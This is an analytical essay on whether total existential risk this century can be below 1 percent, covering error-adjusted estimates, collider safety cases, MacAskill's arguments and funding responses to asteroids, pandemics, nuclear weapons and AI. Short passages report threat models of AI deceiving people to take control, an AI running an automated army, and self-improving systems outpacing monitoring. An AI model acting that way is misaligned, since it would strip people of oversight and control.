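The 1930 example partly supports Wiblin. *what percentage of things that could kill us all are other*, a forum post arguing that most of the danger may be unknown, guesses that experts in 1930 would have named pandemics and war. Engineered disease and nuclear war are new forms of these two risks, so broad categories would have missed only AI. But those experts would have judged war by the weapons they knew and disease by the influenza of 1918. If broad categories cover almost everything, the allowance for unknown risks can be small, but the estimates for familiar categories need to be higher.

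Time also limits the risk, because an unimagined technology would have to be invented and cause a catastrophe within this century. But a century may be enough time, since only seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bombs. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor.

New dangers may also look worse than they are because people have no record of surviving them. Asteroids might seem a likely cause of extinction to someone who did not know that humanity had survived 2,000 centuries of them. If people routinely overestimate unfamiliar risks, the unknown ones may be small. But the same reasoning applies to the whole list of risks, and would also lower the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics.

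The essay on unknown risks describes one other argument as more persuasive, which is that AI will matter more than anything still undiscovered. AI more intelligent than humans could take control of the future or, if it were safe, protect people from dangers they had not foreseen. People whose total is below 1 percent *because* they doubt that such AI will arrive this century cannot use this argument, since they expect humanity to face the unknown dangers without its help.

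These arguments make 0.1 percent a defensible allowance for unknown risks, but they don't justify leaving it at zero.

### The argument-error formula

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that this is only the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. The experts may have made a mistake, and the chance of that can matter far more than a risk as small as one in a billion.

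Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is unsound, and never both, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the chance of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

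The report gives only P(X|A). If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the last term is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

With the same two numbers, the correction would barely change a large estimate, such as 10 percent. Errors can also make a risk look too high, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for mistakes nearly always raises it. Someone with a very high estimate, such as a total existential risk of one in six, should also allow for being wrong, which might well lower their figure.

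Serious flaws in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Only some errors lead to retraction. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results. Outside research, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

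An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99 percent chance of being good enough, the whole argument has only a 97 percent chance.

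The formula's inventors also apply it to their own argument. They suppose, pessimistically, a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the report's estimate. The remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### The particle colliders

Two groups of physicists assessed the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, before it started up. One fear was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched until it consumed the planet. The physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One group used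 this evidence to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that this limit is not small when the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. With a population of 6 billion, it allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that these were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk might well be zero. But both groups had at first suggested that the limits alone showed the experiment was safe, and Kent argued that they did not.

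In the first version of their paper, the second group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. The first group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. With a risk of up to 2 in 100 million per decade, the chance of destroying Earth over that time could be as high as 63 percent.

Kent proposed a much stricter standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste. Those rules call for further precautions until the risk to the small group of people most exposed is below one in a million a year. If human extinction is treated at least as seriously per death, the limit for it is about one in a million billion a year. Kent accepted that a collider's scientific benefits might justify a higher risk, but nobody had made that case.

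Kent took the limits as given, whereas Ord and colleagues asked how likely the limits were to be wrong. The first group's calculation had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent, about 150,000 times the limit the group had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had not corrected for survivor bias. Their correction relied on a complex model of how planets form, so it could be wrong as well.

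The next collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, raised fears about black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because a mistake in one argument need not affect the others.

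They still thought the safety case was incomplete. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance that the safety case is flawed is only 1 in 10,000, then to stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. Nobody had shown that it was. Both colliders ran for years without harm, but that would have been likely even if the risk were thousands of times higher than the reports allowed.

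### How a small doubt changes a low total

Estimates of total existential risk rely on much weaker theory than particle physics does, so the chance that they are wrong is larger. The formula applies in the same way. Take someone whose own estimate of the total is 0.3 percent, but who gives 5 percent credence to Ord's view, meaning they think there is a 5 percent chance that one in six is the right figure. Their overall estimate is

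0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 16.7 ≈ 1.1 percent

They are 95 percent confident in a figure well below 1 percent, yet their total is above it. To stay below 1 percent, the credence c they give to Ord's view must satisfy

0.3 × (1 − c) + 16.7 × c < 1

which means that c must be below about 4.3 percent. The table shows this limit for other starting points. For comparison with one in six, it includes the 6 percent that experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction alone, and the 50 percent that one forum writer gave for AI alone.

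| Own estimate of the total | Most credence they can give to 6% | To one in six | To 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.3% | 12% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Lowering one's own estimate hardly helps. Even someone whose own figure is zero can give Ord's view no more than 6 percent.

The adjustment is for people who estimated the risk assuming their own reasoning was right. Someone who has already raised their estimate to allow for mistakes should not raise it again.

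### When to discount an alarming view

An obvious objection is that this lets the most frightening opinion determine the answer. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, a blog by one of Ord's co-authors on the collider paper, gives the example of people who believe that demons are real and dangerous. A sceptic who moves even 1 percent of the way towards that belief gives it a probability of about 1 percent, and must then do the same for the next strange theory. A hundred separate prophecies of certain doom, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, would add up to a risk of about 1 percent.

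The objection holds when there is good reason to think a view comes from something other than evidence. In the blog's example, someone who hopes to bring down a building with a curse is harmless, unlike someone with a bomb. The objection also holds when a danger should have produced smaller, visible cases but hasn't. If people could summon an army of demons, someone would probably have been filmed summoning a single demon. But according to the blog, people are often too quick to explain away a technical claim by the psychology of those who believe it.

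Koehler similarly suggested to Ord that if uncertainty is a reason for concern, people should worry most about things they have never thought of. Ord agreed that concern requires some positive reason, and said he would worry much less about AI without one. His reasons for concern about AI are that humans control their future because of their intelligence, and that an AI pursuing its own goals could gain by deceiving people and taking control from them.

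The one-in-six view is hard to dismiss on these grounds. Ord describes how the catastrophes could happen, and at least half the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 5 percent or more. Small versions of some of the dangers have also occurred. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe, and after repairs it leaked again within two weeks. None of this shows that one in six is right, but it takes a strong argument to be more than 95 percent sure that it is wrong.

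*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all forecasts of the probability of extinction from AI. If these forecasts are as unreliable as it argues, their unreliability is a reason to distrust the low ones as well as the high ones, so it cannot justify near-certainty that the high ones are wrong.

A better reason for doubt is that the largest numbers on any list of uncertain estimates tend to be too high, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten threats each have a true risk of 0.1 percent, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be 1 percent, and the estimates will add up to about 5 percent on average, although the true total is 1 percent. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics may be inflated in this way. How much to reduce them depends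 on the size of the errors and how much the true risks differ, both of which are unknown.

Independent arguments are the most direct way to justify a low credence. If someone has two separate reasons to think the risk is low, and each has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4 percent, just within the 4.3 percent limit. But if both assume that AI will advance slowly, both could fail if it advances quickly.

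Allowing for unknown risks lowers the credence a person can give to Ord's view while keeping their overall estimate below 1 percent. If their own total is 0.3 percent, adding Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent for unknown risks lowers the maximum credence from 4.3 to 3.7 percent. Adding Ord's 3.3 percent instead puts their total above 1 percent before they allow for any mistake in their reasoning.

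## Judging whether resources will reach a risk once it is noticed

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on how hard people work to prevent it, and forecasters account for that in two ways. A business-as-usual estimate gives the risk if concern and spending stay at today's levels. A response-adjusted estimate includes the effect of the extra effort the forecaster expects.

Ord's estimate of one in six in *The Precipice* already allows for humanity starting to take these risks seriously. He says his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. He compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, which would mean a risk of one in three, twice his estimate. He expects people to remove one of the bullets before anyone pulls the trigger.

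### Counting the same effort twice

Ord's estimate of one in six already includes a halving of the risk, from 33.3 to 16.7 percent, because he expected governments and others to act. Halving it again to 8.3 percent on the grounds that governments will respond counts the same response twice. Only effort beyond what he expected can bring his figure down further.

The opposite mistake is to quote a conditional estimate as an unconditional forecast. Christiano's 50 percent estimate for an AI takeover within three years applies if AI development continues as fast as possible. Someone who expects a slowdown should use a lower number.

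On Ord's figures, people's response would have to remove 97 percent of the business-as-usual risk to bring the total down to 1 percent, and he expects it to remove 50 percent. Someone who thinks the total is already below 1 percent must believe that the dangers are much smaller than Ord thinks, that people will respond much more strongly than he expects, or some of each.

Forecasts can also change the response. Suppose a government will pay for a vaccine programme only if forecasters put the risk of a catastrophic pandemic above 5 percent, and the programme would cut the risk from 8 percent to 2 percent. If they forecast 8 percent, the government acts and the risk falls to 2 percent, but if they forecast 2 percent, it does nothing and the risk stays at 8 percent, so no single forecast can be right. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts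 instead, which here would be 8 percent without the programme and 2 percent with it.

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that predictions of disaster usually underestimate how people will respond. He calls this error sleepwalk bias, because forecasters assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K computer bug. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. Some apparent predictions are also warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

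Readers of Schubert's essay replied with examples of disasters that people did fail to prevent, such as the First World War, which followed a month of open crisis, and the financial crash of 2008. Schubert answered that such cases happen, but less often than people expect. One reader pointed out that testing this claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, and the examples on both sides are hand-picked.

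### MacAskill's case for 1 percent

MacAskill once put existential risk in the 21st century at 20 percent, mainly because he trusted Ord's judgement. When he began writing a book on the long-term future, he tried to form his own view, and his estimate fell to 1 percent. The reasons he gave in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) were meant to set a starting point before looking at any particular technology, and he thought they all pointed to between 0.1 and 1 percent.

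If the coming decades resemble the last century, or the last 20 years, he would put the risk at no more than 0.1 percent. This rests on his judgement of how dangerous those years were, since humanity's survival is only weak evidence that the risk was low.

MacAskill next argued that even if Americans cared only about their own survival, and not about foreigners or future generations, they should pay many trillions of dollars to remove a single percentage point of extinction risk. He said that if the risk is high, something must have gone "wildly wrong" with the decisions of people who have every reason to prevent it.

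He also looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and put them at about 0.1 to 1 percent, rarely more. If people tolerated much higher risks from technology, he would expect regular technological disasters, but new technologies seldom kill large numbers of people. He thinks society is usually too cautious about them.

Finally, he cited Metaculus, whose forecasters then gave about a 0.5 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 95 percent of humanity by 2100. The chance of extinction would be lower still. This is the weakest of his arguments, because forecasts on other Metaculus questions have implied a 12 percent chance of a loss that large.

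The arguments from self-interest, tolerated risk and caution all assume that the people who control a danger will act on their wish to survive. In any situation where that assumption is wrong, all three arguments fail.

Wiblin thought it overconfident to be 99 percent sure of getting through such a chaotic era. He said the United States should arguably have done more to stop itself and others from building nuclear weapons on a massive scale. It did close its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union kept one going, mostly because of odd incentives inside its bureaucracy. MacAskill replied that it is very hard to kill everybody and that almost everyone is trying to prevent it.

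Wiblin largely agreed, except about AI. He thought the most plausible way to kill everyone was to create something that hunted down the survivors, and he put the risk from misaligned AI alone at more than 1 percent. MacAskill answered that developers train AI systems gradually and can watch them, switch them off and start again. He was also unimpressed by the published arguments. Several prominent researchers had dropped the original case for AI risk in favour of newer arguments that existed mainly as blog posts, and he wanted a thorough public argument before raising his estimate much.

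### The exception for wartime

MacAskill thought that people act sensibly, with the large exception of wartime. He attributed 90 percent of the risk to wartime because countries at war tend to do things that are disastrous for themselves. The most convincing story of AI takeover he could think of began with a war between the United States and China, in which the losing side handed control of its automated army to an AI.

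This makes his total very sensitive to the chance of such a war. If the total is 1 percent and 90 percent of it comes from wartime, wartime contributes 0.9 of a percentage point and peacetime 0.1. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 20 percent. The risk is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 percent if the war happens and 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 percent if it does not. Raising the chance of war to 40 percent would nearly double the total, to 1.9 percent. MacAskill doubted that the long peace since 1945 would last. He saw no downward trend in deaths from war, and thought the peace might owe a lot to luck or to American dominance, which he expected to fade.

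*My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of MacAskill's then-unfinished book, disputes this picture of AI. It puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35 percent and treats little of that risk as dependent on war between great powers. If that is right, peace between those powers would leave most of the risk in place.

### How his view changed

By 2025 MacAskill had moved most of his work to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change. Since 2017 he had been comparing two ways of reasoning. The outside view relies on long-run trends and assumes that any given period is unlikely to be special. The inside view looks at the mechanisms in a particular case. By his informal count, people using the inside view had made better predictions about the spread of COVID-19,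 the date of the vaccine, solar power and progress in AI.

He no longer thought the world was preparing adequately. He said people don't know what is coming, and he agreed with Wiblin that present efforts were "merely token". His main worry was that if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, human decisions and institutions would not speed up to match. At that pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day instead of 13 days. He noted that Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, believed his colleagues would probably have acted more aggressively with only 24 hours to decide.

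His 2020 estimate of 1 percent is therefore a poor guide to what he thinks now, and his newer figures are for different outcomes. In March 2025 he gave 1 to 5 percent for a catastrophe this century that ends intelligent life on Earth for good, which would require that no other technological species ever evolved here. In May 2026, replying to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1 percent.

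That number is so low partly because it leaves out AI takeover, after which the AI would do the spreading. MacAskill also thinks the chance that humans would survive such a takeover is perhaps 80 percent or more. But a permanent AI takeover counts towards total existential risk, so his latest figure is not evidence that the total is below 1 percent.

### The money people would be willing to spend

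MacAskill still expects a strong response to some dangers. On 17 March 2025 he developed his earlier argument about self-interest in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, a figure they use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. With 330 million people, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 of a percentage point is worth

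330 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.3 trillion

MacAskill, rounding cautiously, wrote "over $1 trillion", though he did not expect anyone to spend that much. He thought it reflected a latent desire for safety, which people would act on as evidence accumulated that dangers such as engineered pandemics were real. He acknowledged that others expect the world to be taken almost completely by surprise, and that a lot depends on how gradually AI advances.

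Christopher Clay, another participant, doubted that the value of a statistical life reflects what the public wants. He said governments spend far more per life saved on air travel than on preventing disease, and suspected that they do this to avoid blame. Toby Tremlett, who ran the discussion, called the value of a statistical life a yardstick for choosing between small projects. A government might spend far more than $10 million to free a hostage but pass up cheap ways of saving lives elsewhere.

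The arithmetic supports Tremlett's doubt about using the number on this scale. It implies that every American, including children, would pay $10,000 for a tenth of a percentage point and $100,000 for a whole point, which is more than most of them earn in a year. But the argument can hold even if the number is much too high. If the true willingness to pay were a hundred times lower, a tenth of a point would still be worth $33 billion to Americans alone, about 200 times what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2019.

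The harder problem is that people pay according to how much danger they believe they can avert. An official who thinks a programme would cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, rather than a tenth, will value it at a hundredth as much. Latent willingness to pay leads to action only if the right people are convinced in time that a programme would work. Past risks offer some evidence of how often that happens.

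### Asteroids

Asteroid detection is the standard success story. In Big Think's *William MacAskill*, MacAskill says that Spaceguard, NASA's search for large asteroids, shows that people can manage extinction risks if they put their minds to it. NASA began Spaceguard in 1998 and spent $3 million to $5 million a year on it and related work for the next 12 years. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits Earth at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but 1 in 120,000 for the next one. The second figure is lower because astronomers had found 95 percent of these asteroids, and none of those they found was on course to hit. The search reduced the estimated risk twentyfold for at most $60 million, without deflecting any asteroids.

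Money for the next step took much longer to arrive. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided no funds for it. Dreier (2019) reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the search continued for five years on less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 percent of the objects.

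| Fiscal year | NASA spending on planetary defence | What NASA was planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Ground-based searches |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Towing a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid |

The case for searching for asteroids had not changed since 2005. Dreier thinks NASA got more money because the search became useful for other things. Astronauts could not visit an asteroid until somebody had found a suitable one, and NASA used the human spaceflight plans to justify the first two increases. Congress began funding DART before NASA formally proposed it, probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed it had no other planetary missions lined up. The White House had already settled on the 2014 increase when a meteor exploded over the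 Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

Support has remained uneven. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find the remaining objects, needed $170 million in fiscal 2023, according to the National Space Society, but the president's budget proposed about $50 million. A congressional committee restored enough to avoid the worst of the damage. According to an October update from NASA (2026), the spacecraft was still under construction six years after the original deadline for the survey. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) reports that scientists marking the day that summer still wanted "more eyes on the sky".

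The asteroid warning system worked when astronomers needed it. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. A month later its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 percent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts governments. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent, the highest on record for an asteroid impact, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Asteroid 2024 YR4 once feared to strike the Moon now appears harmless*. Observers around the world then refined the estimate of its orbit, and the network called off the alert on 24 February 2025, 59 days after the discovery, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

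ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes the object as the most dangerous asteroid found in 20 years, and the alert as the network's first of this kind. The asteroid still had a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when NASA used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule that out too. An asteroid this size could devastate a city but not threaten humanity's survival. The episode shows how well a response can go when the instruments and procedures already exist. Responders also had advantages they lack with other risks, since nobody profits from asteroids and one country can afford to search for them on everyone's behalf.

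### Pandemics

Spending on pandemics has tended to jump after a scare and then decline. During the bird flu alarm of 2005, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6 billion. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money. Between scares, the routine budget shrank. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

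COVID-19 should have been the best possible demonstration that the danger from pandemics was real. It killed more than a million Americans, and the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that it would cost the United States $16 trillion. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years, about half of 1 percent of that estimated loss, to prepare for future pandemics and other biological threats, but Congress did not provide it.

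Other governments were not much more generous. In 2021 a G20 panel called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, raised about $2 billion in its first two years. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Two of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines were made with mRNA technology.

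Governments spent heavily once COVID-19 had begun. The United States put more than $10 billion into developing and buying vaccines, and the first one reached patients in under a year. This supports MacAskill's claim that people will pay a lot when they can see a danger. But a late response helps only if there is time for it, and an engineered pathogen might leave much less time than COVID-19 did.

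Whether these sums are too small depends on how large the risk is. At $10 million per life, removing Ord's entire one-in-a-million risk from asteroids would be worth $3.3 billion per century to Americans, or $33 million a year. NASA spends several times that, though the money also protects cities from smaller impacts. Removing just a tenth of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics would be worth about $110 billion a year, over six times the yearly amount that Congress declined to provide. If the risk of extinction from pathogens is instead 0.012 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, removing a tenth of it would be worth only about $400 million a year. So society has badly neglected this risk if Ord's estimate is right, but perhaps not if the superforecasters' is, at least where extinction is concerned.

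### Nuclear weapons

Almost everyone has known about the danger of nuclear war since 1945, so lack of awareness cannot explain how the danger has changed since then. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 in 2025. Public alarm probably helped bring the number down. About a million people attended a disarmament rally in New York in June 1982, and around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in 1983. The largest cuts came after the superpowers began signing disarmament treaties in 1987 and the Cold War ended.

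Money made a difference too. In 1991 Congress set aside $400 million for a programme to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The programme went on to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. The risk may not have fallen by the same proportion as the number of warheads, because a war could still involve thousands of them.

More recently, private funders of work on nuclear risk have been leaving as the danger has grown. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest of them, announced in 2021 that it would stop. Russia invaded Ukraine the next year, but private funding still fell, from roughly $50 million a year to about $30 million. China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025, to about 600 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

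Governments spend far more on nuclear weapons than private funders spend on reducing the risk from them. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, about 3,000 times the private funding. Some of that money pays for safer storage and better control. Supporters of the spending would also say that deterrence prevents war. If they are right, part of what is spent on deterrence should also count as reducing the risk, but nobody can tell from the budget how much.

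### Artificial intelligence

AI is the most important case, because it is the largest risk on most lists and the response to it is still developing. Attitudes have changed quickly. MacAskill recalled in 2025 that work on AI takeover had once seemed so speculative that there was almost nowhere to donate or apply for a job outside two small institutes. By 2025 there were dozens of organisations. He had also doubted that such work could achieve much, and says he was wrong.

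The public is worried too. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. MacAskill had earlier told 80,000 Hours that he thought such concern could slow the technology down, even without a world government. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, there was an international outcry and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Scientists could probably have cloned humans by now, and have chosen not to. But MacAskill expected the pressure against such restraint to grow as the technology became cheaper and more countries could use it.

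Government action has also come faster than some people expected. In May 2026 Hutchinson described the American federal government as unusually opposed to AI laws focused on safety. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. MacAskill predicted this sort of response. But nobody yet knows how much the accord will reduce the risk, because its commitments are voluntary and its minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027.

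The money is much more lopsided. Philanthropists spent about $100 million on AI safety research in 2024. That year Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta spent more than $200 billion, about 2,000 times as much, on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. The comparison leaves out the companies' own safety teams, whose budgets are mostly secret. Spending on AI has grown since then. In November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

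Even within the field, some dangers get far fewer resources than others. MacAskill estimates that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing a small group from using AI to take power.

A large ratio does not prove that safety spending is too low, since a little well-directed research might accomplish a lot, as it did with asteroids. But unlike asteroids, a technology can become more dangerous as people invest in it.

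### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern about a problem rises and falls. At first only specialists care. Then some event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved. Next people realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them would have to give something up. Interest declines as they become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it. Finally the problem drops out of view, though interest occasionally revives.

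Downs thought this was most likely when a problem harms only a minority at any one time, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it is not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Pandemic risk fits this pattern between outbreaks. AI risk fits part of it, because AI companies and their customers benefit from the progress that worries them.

Downs observed that the agencies and programmes people create during the enthusiastic phase of the cycle often outlast the enthusiasm. NASA gave planetary defence its own budget line in fiscal 2018, which makes the work harder to drop when interest fades. If the AI companies' new safety teams and auditors last, they could matter more than this year's polls.

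### Why a warning may not be enough

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he calls focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that disasters of similar size had very different effects on policy. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to argue for prevention of earthquake damage, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes, where Congress concentrated on relief. An oil spill could break a political deadlock. Congress had argued about oil pollution law for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a major act the following year.

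On this account, a warning does the most good when people already have a workable plan. People in planetary defence had such plans, but close approaches by asteroids still tended to lead to new laws and instructions without the money to carry them out.

Nobody can also learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so people would have to learn from smaller accidents, and there may not be any. Axios describes the fear that an AI could help build more powerful versions of itself before humans understood what was happening. If such a system were misaligned, people might have little chance to contain or even monitor it before it acted against them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

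Schubert lists five circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster: it arrives too fast, it is hard to see coming, it seems less urgent than other concerns, conflicts or free-riding prevent cooperation, or the problem is technically harder than people thought. Polls suggest that lack of public concern is no longer the main obstacle to addressing AI risk, but the other four circumstances could all apply. Only the first two naturally apply to a large asteroid, and astronomers have largely dealt with those by searching the sky for asteroids.

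### Who pays and who decides

The trillions in MacAskill's calculation are the value to a whole country, but often a much smaller group makes the decision. Imagine an AI company with 10,000 staff that could remove one percentage point of extinction risk by delaying a product. At $10 million per life, the delay is worth $33 trillion to Americans but only $1 billion to the staff. If the staff would lose more than $1 billion by waiting, and care only about their own lives and income, they will release the product. They may also believe that a competitor would release something similar anyway, in which case waiting would make them almost no safer.

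Real employees care about other people, and many AI researchers have said publicly that they are worried. Even so, a government would have to make the companies bear the wider cost before the country's willingness to pay could affect what they do. The same problem arises between countries, because one that slows down bears all the loss of income and military power but shares the safety with everyone else.

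This is a serious objection to using the self-interest argument for AI. The argument works better for asteroids, where a single government can pay for the whole solution without giving up anything else, and for natural pandemics, where each country benefits a lot from its own vaccines.

### When alarm feeds the danger

Attention to a risk can also bring money into the dangerous technology. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter helped start the American effort to build an atomic bomb.

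Warnings can also draw terrorists' attention to a weapon. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of the power of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Two years later someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $600 million in 2001 to more than $4 billion in 2002, and many more laboratories began handling dangerous pathogens. The FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. If so, the attacker got both the expertise and the anthrax from earlier work meant to protect against biological weapons.

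AI companies have a similar history. Hutchinson recalls that OpenAI and DeepMind's early public statements focused heavily on keeping the world safe. Both later helped set off the race that now worries many of the same people. She also points out that if AI advances at a moderate pace, ambitious people have time to notice how useful controlling it would be, while governments may not have time to stop them.

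A response-adjusted estimate has to include these effects as well as the helpful ones. If alarm about AI halves the chance that any one new system causes a catastrophe, but leads companies and governments to build three systems instead of one, the total risk rises by about half.

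## Working out how far each risk must fall

A 1 percent limit on the total can be divided among the risks. If each risk stays within its share, and the shares add up to less than 1 percent, the union bound ensures that the total is below 1 percent too. To meet the limit, no single risk can exceed 1 percent, however well people deal with the others.

### A budget from Ord's figures

Ord's estimates add up to 19 percent. Eliminating the risk from AI would still leave 9 percent, and eliminating engineered pandemics as well would leave 5.7 percent. Four of the risks are each above 1 percent, so all four have to fall. The table shows one way to keep the total within the 1 percent limit.

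| Risk | Ord's estimate | Allowance | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 0.35% | 29 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.2% | 17 times |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | 0.2% | 17 times |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | 0.1% | 20 times |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.3% | 0.08% | 4 times |
| Natural causes, including natural pandemics | 0.02% | 0.02% | None |
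| **Sum** | **19.0%** | **0.95%** | **20 times** |

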